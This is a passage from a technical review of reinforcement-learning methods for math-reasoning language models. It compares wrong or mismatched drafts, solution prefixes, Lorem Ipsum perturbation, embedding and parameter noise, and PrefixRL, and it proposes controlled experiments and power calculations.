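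The training curves fit this. With prefixes, entropy is higher than under ordinary GRPO, especially early in training, and later falls to a similar level. Average reward is lower. There are fewer groups in which all responses receive the same reward, so more groups produce an update. Independent evidence also links higher entropy to more varied responses. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) raised and lowered the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B during GRPO and found an average rank correlation of 0.88 between entropy and the variety of five-word sequences in the model's responses.

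The results don't show the dose response that the explanation would predict. Entropy rose each time Shen and colleagues increased the share of prompts with a prefix, but coverage was best at the lowest share they tried. A mismatch between training and testing could explain this, but the ablation doesn't separate the effect of the mismatch from that of entropy.

The extra updates may also come from the wrong problems. The lower average reward suggests that prefixes mostly make problems harder. Suppose the learner solves an easy problem 98 percent of the time, and a bad prefix cuts this to 80 percent. The share of groups with eight correct rollouts falls from 85 to 17 percent, so many more groups provide a training signal. On a hard problem, a cut from 10 to 5 percent raises the share of groups with no correct rollout from 43 to 66 percent, so fewer groups provide one. In Chen and colleagues'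 experiments, described earlier, training on the hardest problems raised coverage and training on easier ones tended to lower it. It is therefore unclear whether more signal from easy problems would preserve coverage, though practice at recovering from a bad start may be useful in itself.

Higher entropy need not mean useful exploration, and *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) points out that invalid outputs alone can raise it. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) measures the entropy of tokens separately from the entropy of final answers, since a model can vary its wording and still reach the same result. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) treats entropy as a way to stabilize training that can't replace an informative reward. Shen and colleagues measured the entropy of tokens, but their pass@128 scores are better evidence than this entropy that the model still explored usefully.

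### What it predicts for wrong drafts to other problems

Deng's setup meets Shen's main condition because the learner and the draft model come from different families. A draft written for a different problem should be even less familiar to the learner, and among Deng's wrong drafts, these mismatched ones did produce higher entropy than those written for the same problem.

The explanation also predicts that Mathstral-7B would gain less from its own wrong solutions, shuffled among problems, than from Qwen's. This prediction is uncertain, because text about the wrong problem can throw a model off even when the model wrote it. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) took math questions that 15 reasoning models had each solved in all eight attempts, and interrupted each model's reasoning with a passage of its own reasoning about a different question. Average accuracy fell from 100 to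 74.9 percent. One 32-billion-parameter model recovered only 29.3 percent of the time, while the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model recovered 98.4 percent of the time. Mismatch alone may therefore cause the disturbance, though its size depends heavily on the model being trained.

Li and Goyal also found that RL can make models much better at recovering. So a model that sees an irrelevant draft in every prompt should soon learn to skip it, and the disturbance should fade. The extra entropy did fade in Shen's runs, but in Deng's it lasted throughout training, which the unfamiliar-text explanation doesn't predict.

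A stronger objection comes from Deng's run with correct drafts for other problems. If difference matters and correctness doesn't, those drafts should have worked about as well as wrong ones from the same model. Instead, they lowered entropy and led to a worse score on MATH-500.

The explanation could still hold if correct solutions are more familiar to the learner, which is plausible because correct solutions to a standard problem tend to look alike, while wrong ones can go wrong in many ways. Anyone with the drafts could test this with a score from Jang, Park and colleagues (2026). *Learning Beyond What You Sample* compares the typical probability per token that a learner gives to another model's solution with the probability that its writer gave it. Their method trains on the other model's text as a target, so they discard solutions that score below 0.8 as too unfamiliar to learn from.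 If Shen and colleagues are right, low-scoring text is the kind to put in the prompt, and Deng's wrong drafts should score lower than the correct ones.

Shen's results also seem to conflict with Deng's shortcut hypothesis, which holds that seeing wrong work on the same problem leads the learner to patch that work. Shen's prefixes were for the same problem and many were misleading, yet coverage improved. Even with a prefix in every prompt, the learner did no worse than with ordinary GRPO. The two findings are compatible if the learner falls into patching only when it sees a complete solution, since a short opening has no final answer to patch. In that case the harm depends on how much of the solution is shown, which Deng never varied.

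Deng's matched-wrong run does not fit either account well. Despite its higher entropy, its coverage on AIME with the training template was no better than that of no-draft GRPO, though those scores are noisy.

### Whether results on Qwen2.5 carry over

Both of Shen's learners belong to the Qwen2.5 family, which responds unusually to RLVR. In *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 24.1 points from rewarding only answers that matched a wrong label and 29.1 points from correct rewards. Qwen2.5-7B also improved with wrong labels, but Llama and OLMo models mostly barely changed or got worse with such rewards.

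Part of the reason may be that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often wrote Python code in its solutions, although the code was never run. About 65 percent of its MATH-500 solutions included code, and 60.9 percent of these were correct, compared with 28.0 percent of the rest. Training with uninformative rewards raised the share of solutions with code to around 90 percent. *Spurious Rewards* attributes this increase to GRPO's clipping rule, which can amplify a model's existing tendencies.

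Another suspect is memory. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60 percent of each benchmark problem and counted how often they completed the problem word for word:

| Exact completions, percent | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 21.2 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 33.7 | 42.2 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.3 | 20.0 | 0 |
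| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minerva | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

On newly generated arithmetic problems, Wu and colleagues got steady gains only from correct rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, lists clipping, contamination and the starting model's strength as competing explanations and describes the question as open.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that random rewards also produced large gains outside Qwen, in some later checkpoints of OLMo-2, on synthetic problems. They also trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2 on the same rollouts and random rewards. With rollouts from the later checkpoint, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7. The same training text can evidently help one learner much more than another, even when both are versions of the same model.

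None of this directly undermines Shen's comparison, because both arms used correct rewards and started from the same learner. Memorized problems also probably add little to the gap at pass@128, since every version should solve them within 128 tries. But the prefixes might be counteracting something peculiar to Qwen2.5. For example, if GRPO drives Qwen2.5-Math-7B toward solutions in code, an opening in Gemma's prose might keep it using other methods. A learner without that habit would then gain less from the prefixes. The benchmark averages can't rule this out, and Shen and colleagues don't report how often their models wrote code.

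Prompts can also have odd effects on this family. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a blog post that accompanies the first of these studies, describes an irrelevant prompt that, without any training, improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 percent over the default prompt.

Training a Llama or OLMo learner with prefixes from Qwen and from its own family would test the unfamiliar-text explanation. If the explanation is right, the Qwen prefixes should be the ones that help. Deng's learner is not a Qwen model, but Deng's experiment does not replicate Shen's because it used whole drafts for other problems and put one in every prompt.

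## Meaningless text in place of a wrong solution

Many of the openings that helped Shen's learners contained no useful mathematics. *Nonsense Helps* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, May 2026) removed the mathematics altogether. Its method, LoPE (Lorem Perturbation for Exploration), puts random pseudo-Latin in front of problems that the learner has just failed, using words from Lorem Ipsum, the filler text that designers use to mock up a page. If filler works as well as a wrong solution, the mathematics in Deng's drafts is unnecessary.

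### Latin after a failed group

LoPE acts only on groups in which every rollout is wrong, which give GRPO nothing to learn from. For the problem of how many divisors 72 has, it works like this:

1. The learner samples a group of rollouts from the ordinary prompt. If at least one is right, LoPE does nothing.
2. If all are wrong, a program picks words at random from the Lorem Ipsum vocabulary and strings them together, for example "dolor magna sit tempor amet".
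3. The program puts this string before the prompt, and the learner samples new rollouts for the same problem.
4. If some of the new rollouts reach 12 and others don't, the learner can train on them.

The trained model has to solve problems without any Latin, so a success in step 4 must carry over to the bare prompt. The abstract of *Nonsense Helps* describes the resampling but leaves the update open, and two updates are possible. One keeps the Latin in the prompt:

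advantage × ∇ log π(token | Latin, problem, earlier tokens)

This is on-policy, like Deng's update, and relies on the learner to generalize from prompts with Latin to prompts without it. The other removes the Latin first:

advantage × ∇ log π(token | problem, earlier tokens)

This trains the learner on the prompt used in testing, but the rollout is now off-policy because the learner wrote it in response to a different prompt. Suppose one of its tokens had a probability of 0.30 with the Latin and has 0.10 without it. The standard correction, importance sampling, multiplies the token's contribution by 0.10/0.30, or one-third. Solutions that the learner would almost never produce from the bare prompt therefore get almost no weight, and those are the solutions the Latin was meant to elicit. Leaving out the correction keeps their weight but can make training unstable.

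### What the Latin adds to a second try

LoPE samples more than ordinary GRPO because it gives failed problems a second round of rollouts. A fair baseline therefore also gets a second round, using the original prompt. Huang and colleagues found that LoPE did significantly better than this baseline with models of 1.7, 4 and 7 billion parameters.

Resampling alone seems to do little. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored 76.92 percent before training, 82.71 after GRPO and 82.18 after GRPO with a second round from the original prompt.

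*Lorem Ipsum Makes LLMs Smarter. No, Seriously* (ww-w.ai, 2026), a blog summary of the paper, gives scores for the larger models but compares them with plain GRPO. With the 4-billion-parameter model, LoPE raised the average over several mathematics benchmarks from 49.37 to 53.99 percent, and MATH-500 from 77.80 to 82.60. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the average rose by 6.20 points. Of 352 hard questions, LoPE solved 50 that no other method solved. That count means little without the same count for the other methods, because random sampling lets every method solve a few questions that the others happen to miss.

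ww-w.ai also reports that LoPE multiplies the advantage of rare successes by 2.1 to 5.0 compared with ordinary resampling. GRPO's formula doesn't do this by itself. If k of G rollouts are right, each right one gets an advantage of √((G−k)/k), whatever the prompt contained. A larger advantage for equally rare successes needs some extra weighting or a different way of forming the groups.

Scores for all the relevant versions are available for programming. The Hugging Face user shrango, in *Qwen3-4B-Base — TACO code RL (lorem)*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 7,432 programming problems, with a reward for passing tests:

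| Percent solved | HumanEval | MBPP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 76.83 | 49.00 | 62.91 |
| GRPO | 84.15 | 60.60 | 72.38 |
| GRPO, resampling with the original prompt | 84.76 | 57.40 | 71.08 |
| GRPO, resampling with Latin | 85.98 | 66.00 | 75.99 |
| GRPO, resampling with Latin, plus "shaping" | 81.71 | 66.20 | 73.96 |

Latin beats plain resampling by an average of 4.9 points on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python tasks. Most of that gain comes from MBPP, where the lead is 8.6 points. On HumanEval, Latin solves two more of the 164 problems.

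The card lists one result per method and no repeated runs. Plain resampling scores 3.2 points below GRPO on MBPP, even though a second try should provide at least as much training signal. The results may therefore vary by several points between runs. The test prompts also differed from the training prompts, which asked the model to reason inside special tags. Training with random text might make a model less sensitive to such a change, which would raise its score without making it better at programming.

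### Why a new prompt might rescue failed problems

The Latin helps only if it raises the learner's success rate on the failed problems. The usual explanation is that it makes the rollouts more varied, but more varied wrong answers are no use. The Latin could raise the success rate on these problems without raising it on average across all problems, because LoPE selects problems on which the original prompt did badly.

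Suppose that wording matters a great deal, and differently for each problem:

| | Success rate, ordinary prompt | Success rate with Latin |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the problems | 20% | 0% |
| The other half | 0% | 20% |

Both prompts have an average success rate of 10 percent. With the ordinary prompt, all eight attempts in a group fail on every problem in the second half and on 17 percent of those in the first. The second half therefore makes up 86 percent of the failed problems. Another round with the ordinary prompt would produce a right answer for 12 percent of the failed problems, while a round with Latin would produce one for 71 percent.

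Real differences between prompts must be much smaller, but the same selection effect would apply. It would not help Deng's learner, which gets a draft with every problem, including those it would have solved without one.

If a problem's original wording is part of what keeps the model from solving it, deleting text should also help. In *Less Noise, More Voice*, Guo, Hu and colleagues identify prompt tokens that interfere with solving the problem and remove them before sampling. They then train the learner on the successful rollouts paired with the original prompt, so that it learns to ignore the interfering tokens. This method significantly outperformed GRPO.

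By contrast, *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) added different ideas to a model's prompts at test time, without training, and found that ideas unrelated to the task failed to improve performance and sometimes lowered it. Ideas directly related to the question helped most. If irrelevant text only changed which problems a model could solve, mixing several such prompts should have increased the number solved at least once. Perhaps an irrelevant idea misleads the model in a way that pseudo-Latin doesn't.

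### Predictable nonsense

Not every kind of nonsense worked in LoPE. Huang and colleagues found that other random sequences based on Latin were also effective if they had low perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens))

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/25, the perplexity is 25. The model is then as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens.

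Random text can have low perplexity if it draws on a small set of familiar words. Suppose words are drawn uniformly from a list of 100, and each word has two tokens, the first of which identifies it. A model that has learned the list gives the first token a probability of 1/100 and the second a probability of 1, so the perplexity is √100, or 10. Tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 100,000 would have a perplexity of at least 100,000.

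According to ww-w.ai, the effective sequences had a perplexity of about 25. Random characters and high-perplexity gibberish did not work well. Neither did text in the model's main training language, which ww-w.ai attributes to interference from the text's meaning.

Low perplexity is therefore not enough, since ordinary English is usually easy for these models to predict yet did worse than Latin. The inserted text may have to resemble language closely enough for the model to process it normally, but carry no meaning that affects the solution. This explanation fits the results, but others are possible because the Latin sequences differ from the English ones in language as well as in meaning. Testing random English words with a perplexity near 25, or a meaningful passage of real Latin, would help separate the effects of language and meaning.

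These findings also limit the unfamiliar-text explanation, because random characters are the least like what the learner would write, yet they did poorly in LoPE. A middle range of unfamiliarity may be useful.

Deng's drafts look like a bad choice by LoPE's standards because they are in the learner's own language, concern its subject and contain numbers it could copy. However, Deng's learner sees a draft in every prompt, so it can learn to ignore the interference. LoPE's learner gets less practice because it sees the inserted text only after it fails.

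### Noise without any words

Researchers have also varied rollouts without adding text. A language model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, before processing it. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) inserted random embeddings, which correspond to no word, and found that they influenced the model's reasoning most near the start and less later. Random input could therefore change which approach a model takes without affecting most of the later calculation. Pseudo-Latin may work the same way, but these measurements covered only random embeddings.

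EDEN, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Policy Rollouts*, introduced, applies this kind of noise during training. For each problem, the learner writes 12 rollouts from the ordinary prompt and four from a prompt with one extra embedding at the end. EDEN makes the extra embedding by adding noise to an anchor, the embedding of a real token:

noisy embedding = e + ρ × (‖e‖/√d) × ε

Here e is the anchor, ‖e‖ is its length as a vector, d is how many numbers it contains, and ε is a list of d random numbers from a standard normal distribution. The setting ρ fixes the size of the noise relative to the anchor, so at ρ = 0.12 the noise is about 12 percent as long as the anchor. The four rollouts share an anchor, but each gets its own noise.

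EDEN removes the extra embedding before the update, so the learner trains on the ordinary prompt. Instead of applying an importance-sampling correction, EDEN keeps only the half of the noisy rollouts with the largest advantages, positive or negative, and halves those advantages. When Liu and colleagues used all the noisy rollouts, training became unstable and accuracy fell.

They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B three times with each method. Average pass@8 on MATH-500 and GSM8K was 69.00 percent with EDEN and 66.06 with GRPO. The standard deviations between runs were 0.53 and 0.90 points, so the gain is unlikely to be a matter of lucky seeds. They then changed the extra embedding:

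| Training of Qwen2.5-0.5B | pass@8, percent |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.36 |
| EDEN | 69.01 |
| Anchor without noise | 66.51 |
| Noise without an anchor | 65.45 |
| A new random anchor for each rollout | 65.81 |
| One random anchor throughout training | 67.78 |

An extra token alone made almost no difference, and noise without an anchor did slightly worse than GRPO. As with LoPE, the kind of disturbance matters. Doubling GRPO's rollouts to 32 per problem didn't help either, and it scored 66.21.

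EDEN uses no more training rollouts than GRPO, but choosing the anchors requires additional rollouts. For each model, Liu and colleagues tested 32 candidates on 200 prompts with eight rollouts each, for a total of 51,200 rollouts. This is as many as 25 training steps use, or about 6 percent of the sampling in the small model's 400-step run and about 1 percent in the larger models' 2,000-step runs.

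*Learning to Explore with Parameter-Space Noise* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) perturbs the model's weights rather than its prompt. Its method, PSN-RLVR, adds Gaussian noise to the weights and keeps that noise fixed throughout each rollout, so the whole solution comes from one slightly altered model. By contrast, raising the sampling temperature adds randomness at every token, which can disrupt a long argument partway through.

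The update applies to the original weights, with an importance-sampling ratio capped at 10. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average pass@256 over five mathematics benchmarks was 79.5 percent, compared with 74.7 percent for GRPO. The importance-sampling correction seems essential, because fixed noise without it reached only 74.3 percent. The best version first samples two test rollouts per problem to set the amount of noise for each batch, which slows training by about 8 percent compared with fixed noise.

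The benefit nearly disappeared on a newer model. With Qwen3-4B-Base, pass@256 rose only from 72.0 to 72.5 percent, and pass@1 fell from 33.8 to 31.9 percent.

Some of the newly solved problems may also be flawed positives. Bai and colleagues present one as evidence of a new solution strategy. It asks how many red-and-blue colorings of an octagon's eight vertices allow a rotation that takes every blue vertex to a position that was red. The correct total is 115 of 256, and the solution they print reaches it with the wrong counts:

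| Blue vertices | 0 or 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed solution | 9 | 20 | 40 | 46 | 115 |
| Correct count | 9 | 28 | 56 | 22 | 115 |

The printed solution wrongly excludes pairs of adjacent blue vertices, since a quarter turn moves both to red positions, but its errors happen to cancel.

EDEN and PSN-RLVR show that a learner can gain from disturbed rollouts that add no outside mathematical knowledge, but neither shows that Deng's drafts work this way.

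### The missing control, worked out

LoPE can't stand in for the nonsense-text control that Deng's experiment lacks, because too much differs between them:

| | Deng | LoPE |
|---|---|---|
| Learner | Mathstral-7B | Models of 1.7, 4 and 7 billion parameters, including two Qwen3 base models |
| When the text appears | In every training prompt | Only after a whole group fails |
| Where it appears | After the problem, under "Thinking:" | Before the prompt |
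| Extra rollouts | None | A second round on failed problems |
| Gain over GRPO on MATH-500 | 1.16 points | 4.80 points (4-billion-parameter model) |

LoPE's gain in the last row includes any benefit from the extra rollouts, from choosing failed problems and from using a different learner, so it doesn't show that nonsense is four times as useful as a wrong solution.

The direct test would keep Deng's recipe but replace each draft with pseudo-Latin of the same length in tokens. The template, its warning about errors and the test prompt would stay the same, and all 16 rollouts for a problem would share one text. Matching the length would ensure that any difference came from the text's content. The test would also need new runs of mismatched-wrong and no-draft GRPO for comparison.

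If training with Latin text worked as well as training with wrong drafts, and both beat GRPO without drafts, the drafts' mathematics would be unnecessary for the improvement. The low score from training with correct drafts for other problems would then suggest that some mathematical content is harmful.

If Latin did no better than "N/A", the content of the drafts would matter. The next step would be to shuffle the words of each wrong draft, which would keep its vocabulary and numbers but destroy its reasoning. If the shuffled drafts worked, that would show that mathematical words are enough. Failure would suggest that the learner needs a connected argument, even a wrong one.

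A second experiment could test the timing. After a failed group, the learner would sample again with the original prompt alone, with Latin added, or with another problem's wrong draft added, using the same number of rollouts for each. This would compare LoPE's text with Deng's on the same learner and problems.

The small size of Deng's gain makes all of this expensive. Nobody has measured how much Mathstral-7B's score varies between training runs, but Liu and colleagues' small model had a standard deviation of about one point on MATH-500. With that much variation, an 80 percent chance of detecting a 1.16-point difference at the usual 5 percent level requires about

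2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1/1.16)² ≈ 12 runs per condition

Testing three conditions would take 36 runs of 30 hours each, or 45 days on one GPU. Even then, the 95 percent interval for the difference between Latin and wrong drafts would be about ±0.85 points. A tie could rule out that the drafts' content accounts for the whole gain, but not that it accounts for half. One run per condition would take about four days and could reliably detect only differences of about four points or more.

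## Correct partial solutions, and another solved problem, in the prompt

In Deng's method, the learner practices with extra text in its prompt, and the improvement has to transfer to prompts without that text. A gain of about one point is too small to show how well it transfers. Putting the correct opening of a solution in the prompt produces much larger gains, which makes the transfer easier to study. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained learners this way in *Reuse your FLOPs*, and also ran a small experiment that resembles Deng's, in which the prompt held a different problem and its solution.

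### Continuing a rare success

Their method, PrefixRL, is meant for problems that the learner almost never solves:

1. The untrained learner samples solutions to a problem until one reaches the right final answer.
2. A program cuts this solution at three random points, between 40 and 80 percent of the way through, which gives three prefixes.
3. The learner trains on four prompts, the bare problem and the problem followed by each prefix.

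For the problem of how many divisors 72 has, a prefix might be "Since 72 = 2³ × 3², every divisor has the form 2ᵃ × 3ᵇ". The learner would then have to count the choices for a and b. The update applies only to the tokens the learner writes after the prefix. Each prompt gets eight rollouts, and each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, as in Dr. GRPO.

The main model that Setlur and colleagues trained was Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which they first fine-tuned to reason at length. They chose 1,000 competition-style problems that it had failed in all 512 attempts, and the training set had 4,000 prompts. On the problems they examined, accuracy stayed near zero as the prefix of a correct solution grew, then jumped once it included a key idea.

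PrefixRL raised pass@1 from 38.2 to 61.3 percent on AIME 2025 and from 29.2 to 49.4 percent on HMMT 2025, a harder student competition. On AIME 2025, it scored 12 points higher than the strongest baseline, which fine-tuned the learner on the same correct solutions and then ran ordinary RL. On the training problems, given without prefixes, PrefixRL matched this baseline's accuracy with about half the compute, including the compute used to find the correct solutions, and finished more than 45 points ahead. It also beat LUFFY, a method that trains directly on the correct solutions.

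The lead on AIME 2025 grew with the number of samples, k, to 18 points at k = 8 and 28 at k = 64. Random guessing would score only about 6 percent at k = 64, so it can't explain much of the lead. The result is good evidence that text in the prompt can expand the set of problems a learner solves.

Some of the "correct" solutions may contain flawed reasoning, because the check covered only the final answer and most of these solutions probably took hundreds of attempts to find. Deng's judges read correct answers to AIME problems that at least one model had never solved, and found that nearly all came from wrong reasoning. So some of Setlur's prefixes probably come from flawed solutions. They could still help, since a solution that goes wrong near the end can start well.

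Prefixes from another model family also helped. Qwen3-4B's prefixes helped the Llama learner about as much as its own did, but Llama's prefixes were noticeably less useful to a Qwen learner. Shen and colleagues had found that openings from other families helped more than the learner's own. Correct openings from another family had no visible advantage, and the strength of the model that wrote them seems to have mattered more than its family.

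A separate test found a smaller gain. *Max Out GRPO Signal* compared PrefixRL with ordinary GRPO on Qwen3-1.7B, using the same compute for both and averaging three training runs:

| Percent solved, one try | GRPO | PrefixRL | Adjusted prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 63.7 | 65.4 | 70.1 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 10.1 | 13.7 | 17.2 |
| Held-out hard problems | 30.1 | 36.2 | 48.2 |

The learner was smaller and the prefixes came from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so this was not an exact replication. The last column shows the paper's own method, AdaPrefix-GRPO, which adjusts the length of the prefixes so that about half of all rollouts succeed. As the learner improves, a fixed prefix makes more and more problems too easy to provide a signal.

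### Back-generalization and shared parameters

In PrefixRL, the model also trains on problems without prefixes, so some of its improvement on them could come from ordinary RL. Setlur and colleagues therefore ran a version that trained only on prompts with prefixes. Accuracy rose first at prefix lengths close to those used in training, then at shorter ones, and finally with no prefix, an effect they call back-generalization.

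Transfer was slower when all the training prefixes were long, though accuracy on problems without a prefix had still improved after 800 steps. When Llama was trained with long prefixes from Qwen, there was little transfer after 800 steps.

A lookup table that stores separate next-token probabilities for every possible context could not learn this way. Training on "problem + prefix" changes only the entries for contexts that begin with that text. The entry for the bare problem doesn't change, so the learner starts its answer just as before. It could benefit only if it happened to write the exact prefix itself, reaching an entry that training had improved. Researchers call this stitching, and for a prefix of thousands of tokens, the chance of it happening is practically zero.

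A neural network uses the same parameters for every context, so training it in one context can change its behavior in another. In a toy model of this effect, the learner has one parameter, w, that applies with or without the prefix, and another, b, that applies only with it. The learner finds the right method with probability σ(w) on the bare problem and σ(w + b) with the prefix, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Initially, w is −4 and b is 2.

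Training with the prefix pushes up the sum w + b. Each parameter affects the sum equally, so each rises by the same amount. By the time the sum has gone from −2 to 2, w is −2 and b is 4:

| Chance of finding the method | Before training | After training with the prefix only |
|---|---|---|
| With the prefix | 12% | 88% |
| Bare problem, shared parameter | 1.8% | 12% |
| Bare problem, lookup table | 1.8% | 1.8% |

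The model gets better at the bare problem without practicing on it. The chance that a group of eight rollouts contains a success rises from 14 to 64 percent, which makes ordinary RL on the bare problem feasible. This is a plausible reason for including the bare problems in training.

Transfer can also fail in the toy model. If all the learning went into b, the learner would do well with the prefix but would not improve without it. This seems to have happened in Deng's run with correct drafts for the same problem, where copying the answer earned the reward.

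The same reasoning applies to wrong drafts for other problems. Stitching can't help here, because the thinking section holds "N/A" during testing and nothing the learner writes afterward can turn the prompt into one it saw in training. The learner's improvement of almost 18 points on MATH-500 must therefore come through shared parameters. Ordinary GRPO would also need shared parameters to improve on these problems, because they are new and a lookup table wouldn't improve on them. Deng's learner has to generalize both to new problems and to a prompt without a draft.

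Mismatched-wrong drafts may make that second step fairly easy. A habit that depends on the draft seldom earns reward when the draft is wrong and for a different problem. In the toy model, raising b therefore gains little reward, so training should mostly change w. This agrees with Deng's argument that the bare prompt is a special case of the training prompt, but it also suggests that the draft itself contributes little.

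Setlur and colleagues also looked for signs of shared learning in the learner's answers. They trained on prefixes of a single solution and counted how often the answers mentioned particular theorems. At first, about 90 percent of answers to prompts with prefixes mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, as did many of the prefixes. That share fell steadily during training, while Dirichlet's theorem, which had appeared in under 2 percent of answers, became more common. Answers to the bare problem shifted in the same way. A learner can evidently abandon an approach that often appears in its prompts, and also avoid it when given only the problem. Mentions of a theorem are only a rough measure of how a model solves a problem, and Setlur and colleagues tracked them in detail for just two problems.

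### What the consistency theorem covers

Training on altered prompts could in principle reward the wrong behavior. Setlur and colleagues prove that PrefixRL avoids this at its optimum. Any learner that gets the highest possible total reward on the prompts with prefixes and the bare problems together also gets the highest possible reward on the bare problems alone. The theorem assumes that every prefix comes from a correct solution and that some setting of the learner's parameters would write all of those solutions with certainty.

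The proof, applied to their 4,000 prompts, starts from the limit of 1 point per prompt, which means the total can't exceed 4,000. A learner that always writes the stored solutions gets all 1,000 bare problems right. It also gets the other 3,000 prompts right, because it continues each prefix with the rest of the same solution. The maximum is therefore 4,000, and a learner can reach it only by solving every bare problem.

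The theorem doesn't cover wrong drafts. A learner can't solve the divisor problem by finishing a wrong solution to the ball problem, so the stored solutions no longer guarantee that a perfect score is possible. One could instead assume that some setting of the parameters solves every problem whatever the draft contains, which is reasonable because a learner can ignore a draft.

Deng's training would still not include the bare prompts. A learner that solved every problem when given a draft, and none when given "N/A", would get full marks in mismatched-wrong training and zero in testing. Nothing suggests that real training produces such a learner, but only experiments can rule it out. Even for PrefixRL, the theorem applies only to perfect learners, not to one that stops training well short of perfection.

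Setlur and colleagues also prove that the gap in learning speed between ordinary RL and RL with correct prefixes can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. Suppose the only rewarded answer is a hidden string of 20 binary digits. Ordinary RL has to guess the entire string, which succeeds about once in a million tries. A learner that sees the first 19 digits has to guess only the last, and succeeds half the time. It can then learn the last two digits, then the last three, and so on back to the start. This advantage depends on prefixes that contain part of the answer. A wrong solution to another problem reveals none of the digits, so Deng's drafts don't help exploration in this way.

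### A different solved problem in the prompt

The experiment closest to Deng's used three hard problems:

- **League:** A league has 16 teams in the East and 14 in the West. Within each division, every team has played every other once. If the league adds games between the divisions, what is the smallest k for which every team can play exactly k games? The answer is 29.
- **Friends:** In a group of 300 people, everyone has fewer than k friends. How small can k be if, in some such groups, no set of new friendships would bring everyone to exactly k? The answer is 151.
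- **Sphere:** A projection of a sphere onto a plane gives the parabola y = x². The question asks about the position of the point of projection. The answer is 3.

The league and friends problems can both be drawn with dots for the teams or people and lines for the games or friendships. The question in both is then whether every dot can have exactly k lines. The sphere problem is unrelated. In the league problem, the 16 Eastern teams each need k − 15 more games and the 14 Western teams each need k − 13. Every new game pairs an Eastern team with a Western team, so 16(k − 15) = 14(k − 13), which gives k = 29.

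Setlur and colleagues ran 100 steps of RL on one problem, with another problem and its full correct solution also in the prompt. The reward depended only on the problem being asked.

| Training | pass@4, league | pass@4, friends |
|---|---|---|
| League alone | 18% | Little transfer |
| League, with the solved friends problem in the prompt | 63% | 60% |

Putting the solved friends problem in the prompt more than tripled the learner's score on the league problem. Surprisingly, the learner also became able to solve the friends problem, although training never required it to. Swapping the two problems gave similar results. With an unrelated problem in the prompt, the learner did about as well as with ordinary RL on the target problem alone.

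Memorizing the friends solution probably doesn't explain the 60 percent. Setlur and colleagues found that training barely changed the learner's probability of writing that exact solution. The trained learner was more likely to write a different text that reached the same answer. They suggest that the learner returns to ideas from the friends solution while working on the league problem, and that the reward strengthens internal states it uses for both problems.

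The starting success rates are unclear. The main text gives a pass@32 below 1 percent for all three problems, while the appendix lists pass@16 values of 0.063 to 0.119. These agree only if the appendix values are percentages. Either way, the untrained learner almost never solved the problems within four tries, so the uncertainty doesn't affect the large difference between 18 and 63 percent.

This experiment is far smaller than Deng's. It has one related pair, selected by hand, and it measures success on the training problems. All the solutions in the prompts are correct. Deng shuffled 8,888 drafts at random and tested on new problems, many of which the learner could already solve.

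Given those limits, the unrelated pairs are the better guide to Deng's method, because a random shuffle sometimes matches two problems that use the same technique but most pairs have little in common. Setlur's result then predicts a score close to ordinary RL's, which is roughly what Deng found. Both learners trained with mismatched drafts finished within two points of no-draft GRPO, and single training runs could easily differ by that much.

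Deng found that wrong drafts helped more than correct ones, which counts against the explanation that related pairs within the shuffle might produce a small average gain. Related correct solutions helped Setlur's learner, so if that explanation were right, we would expect Deng's correct drafts to help more.

The experiment also weakens Deng's suggestion that correct drafts do harm because the learner infers the hidden problem and relies on its solution. Setlur's learner didn't have to infer the other problem, which was in the prompt. An unrelated solution did no visible harm, and a related one helped enormously. Perhaps Deng's learner was confused because its prompt didn't indicate that the draft was for a different problem. Adding the draft's own question to the prompt would test this. Pairing each problem with the most similar problem instead of a random one would show whether relatedness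 matters for wrong drafts too.

### Training with help, testing without it

Several other methods give the learner help that it won't have later, and they differ mainly in how they prepare it for when that help is removed. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) uses the shortest opening of a human-written solution from which the untrained learner succeeds at least once. It adds an instruction to build on that opening, and trains on equal numbers of prompts with and without this help. On 256 problems that Qwen3-4B had failed in all 128 attempts, pass@16 was 32.9 percent with ordinary RL and 42.5 percent with POPE.

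Qu and colleagues attribute the transfer to overlap between the model's reasoning with and without the opening. A reasoning model that continues from an opening often goes back over earlier steps, so it practices on ideas that it could also reach from the problem alone. To test this, they told the learner not to repeat, paraphrase or mention anything in the opening. It then solved more problems with the opening and fewer without it, as the explanation predicts.

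This suggests a problem with irrelevant drafts. A learner that skips the draft writes much the same answer with or without it, so the transfer is nearly perfect, but the draft has contributed nothing. A useful draft has to change what the learner writes to something the learner could also write without it. A draft might do this by disturbing the learner enough that it tries an unusual method, but nobody has shown that Deng's drafts do.

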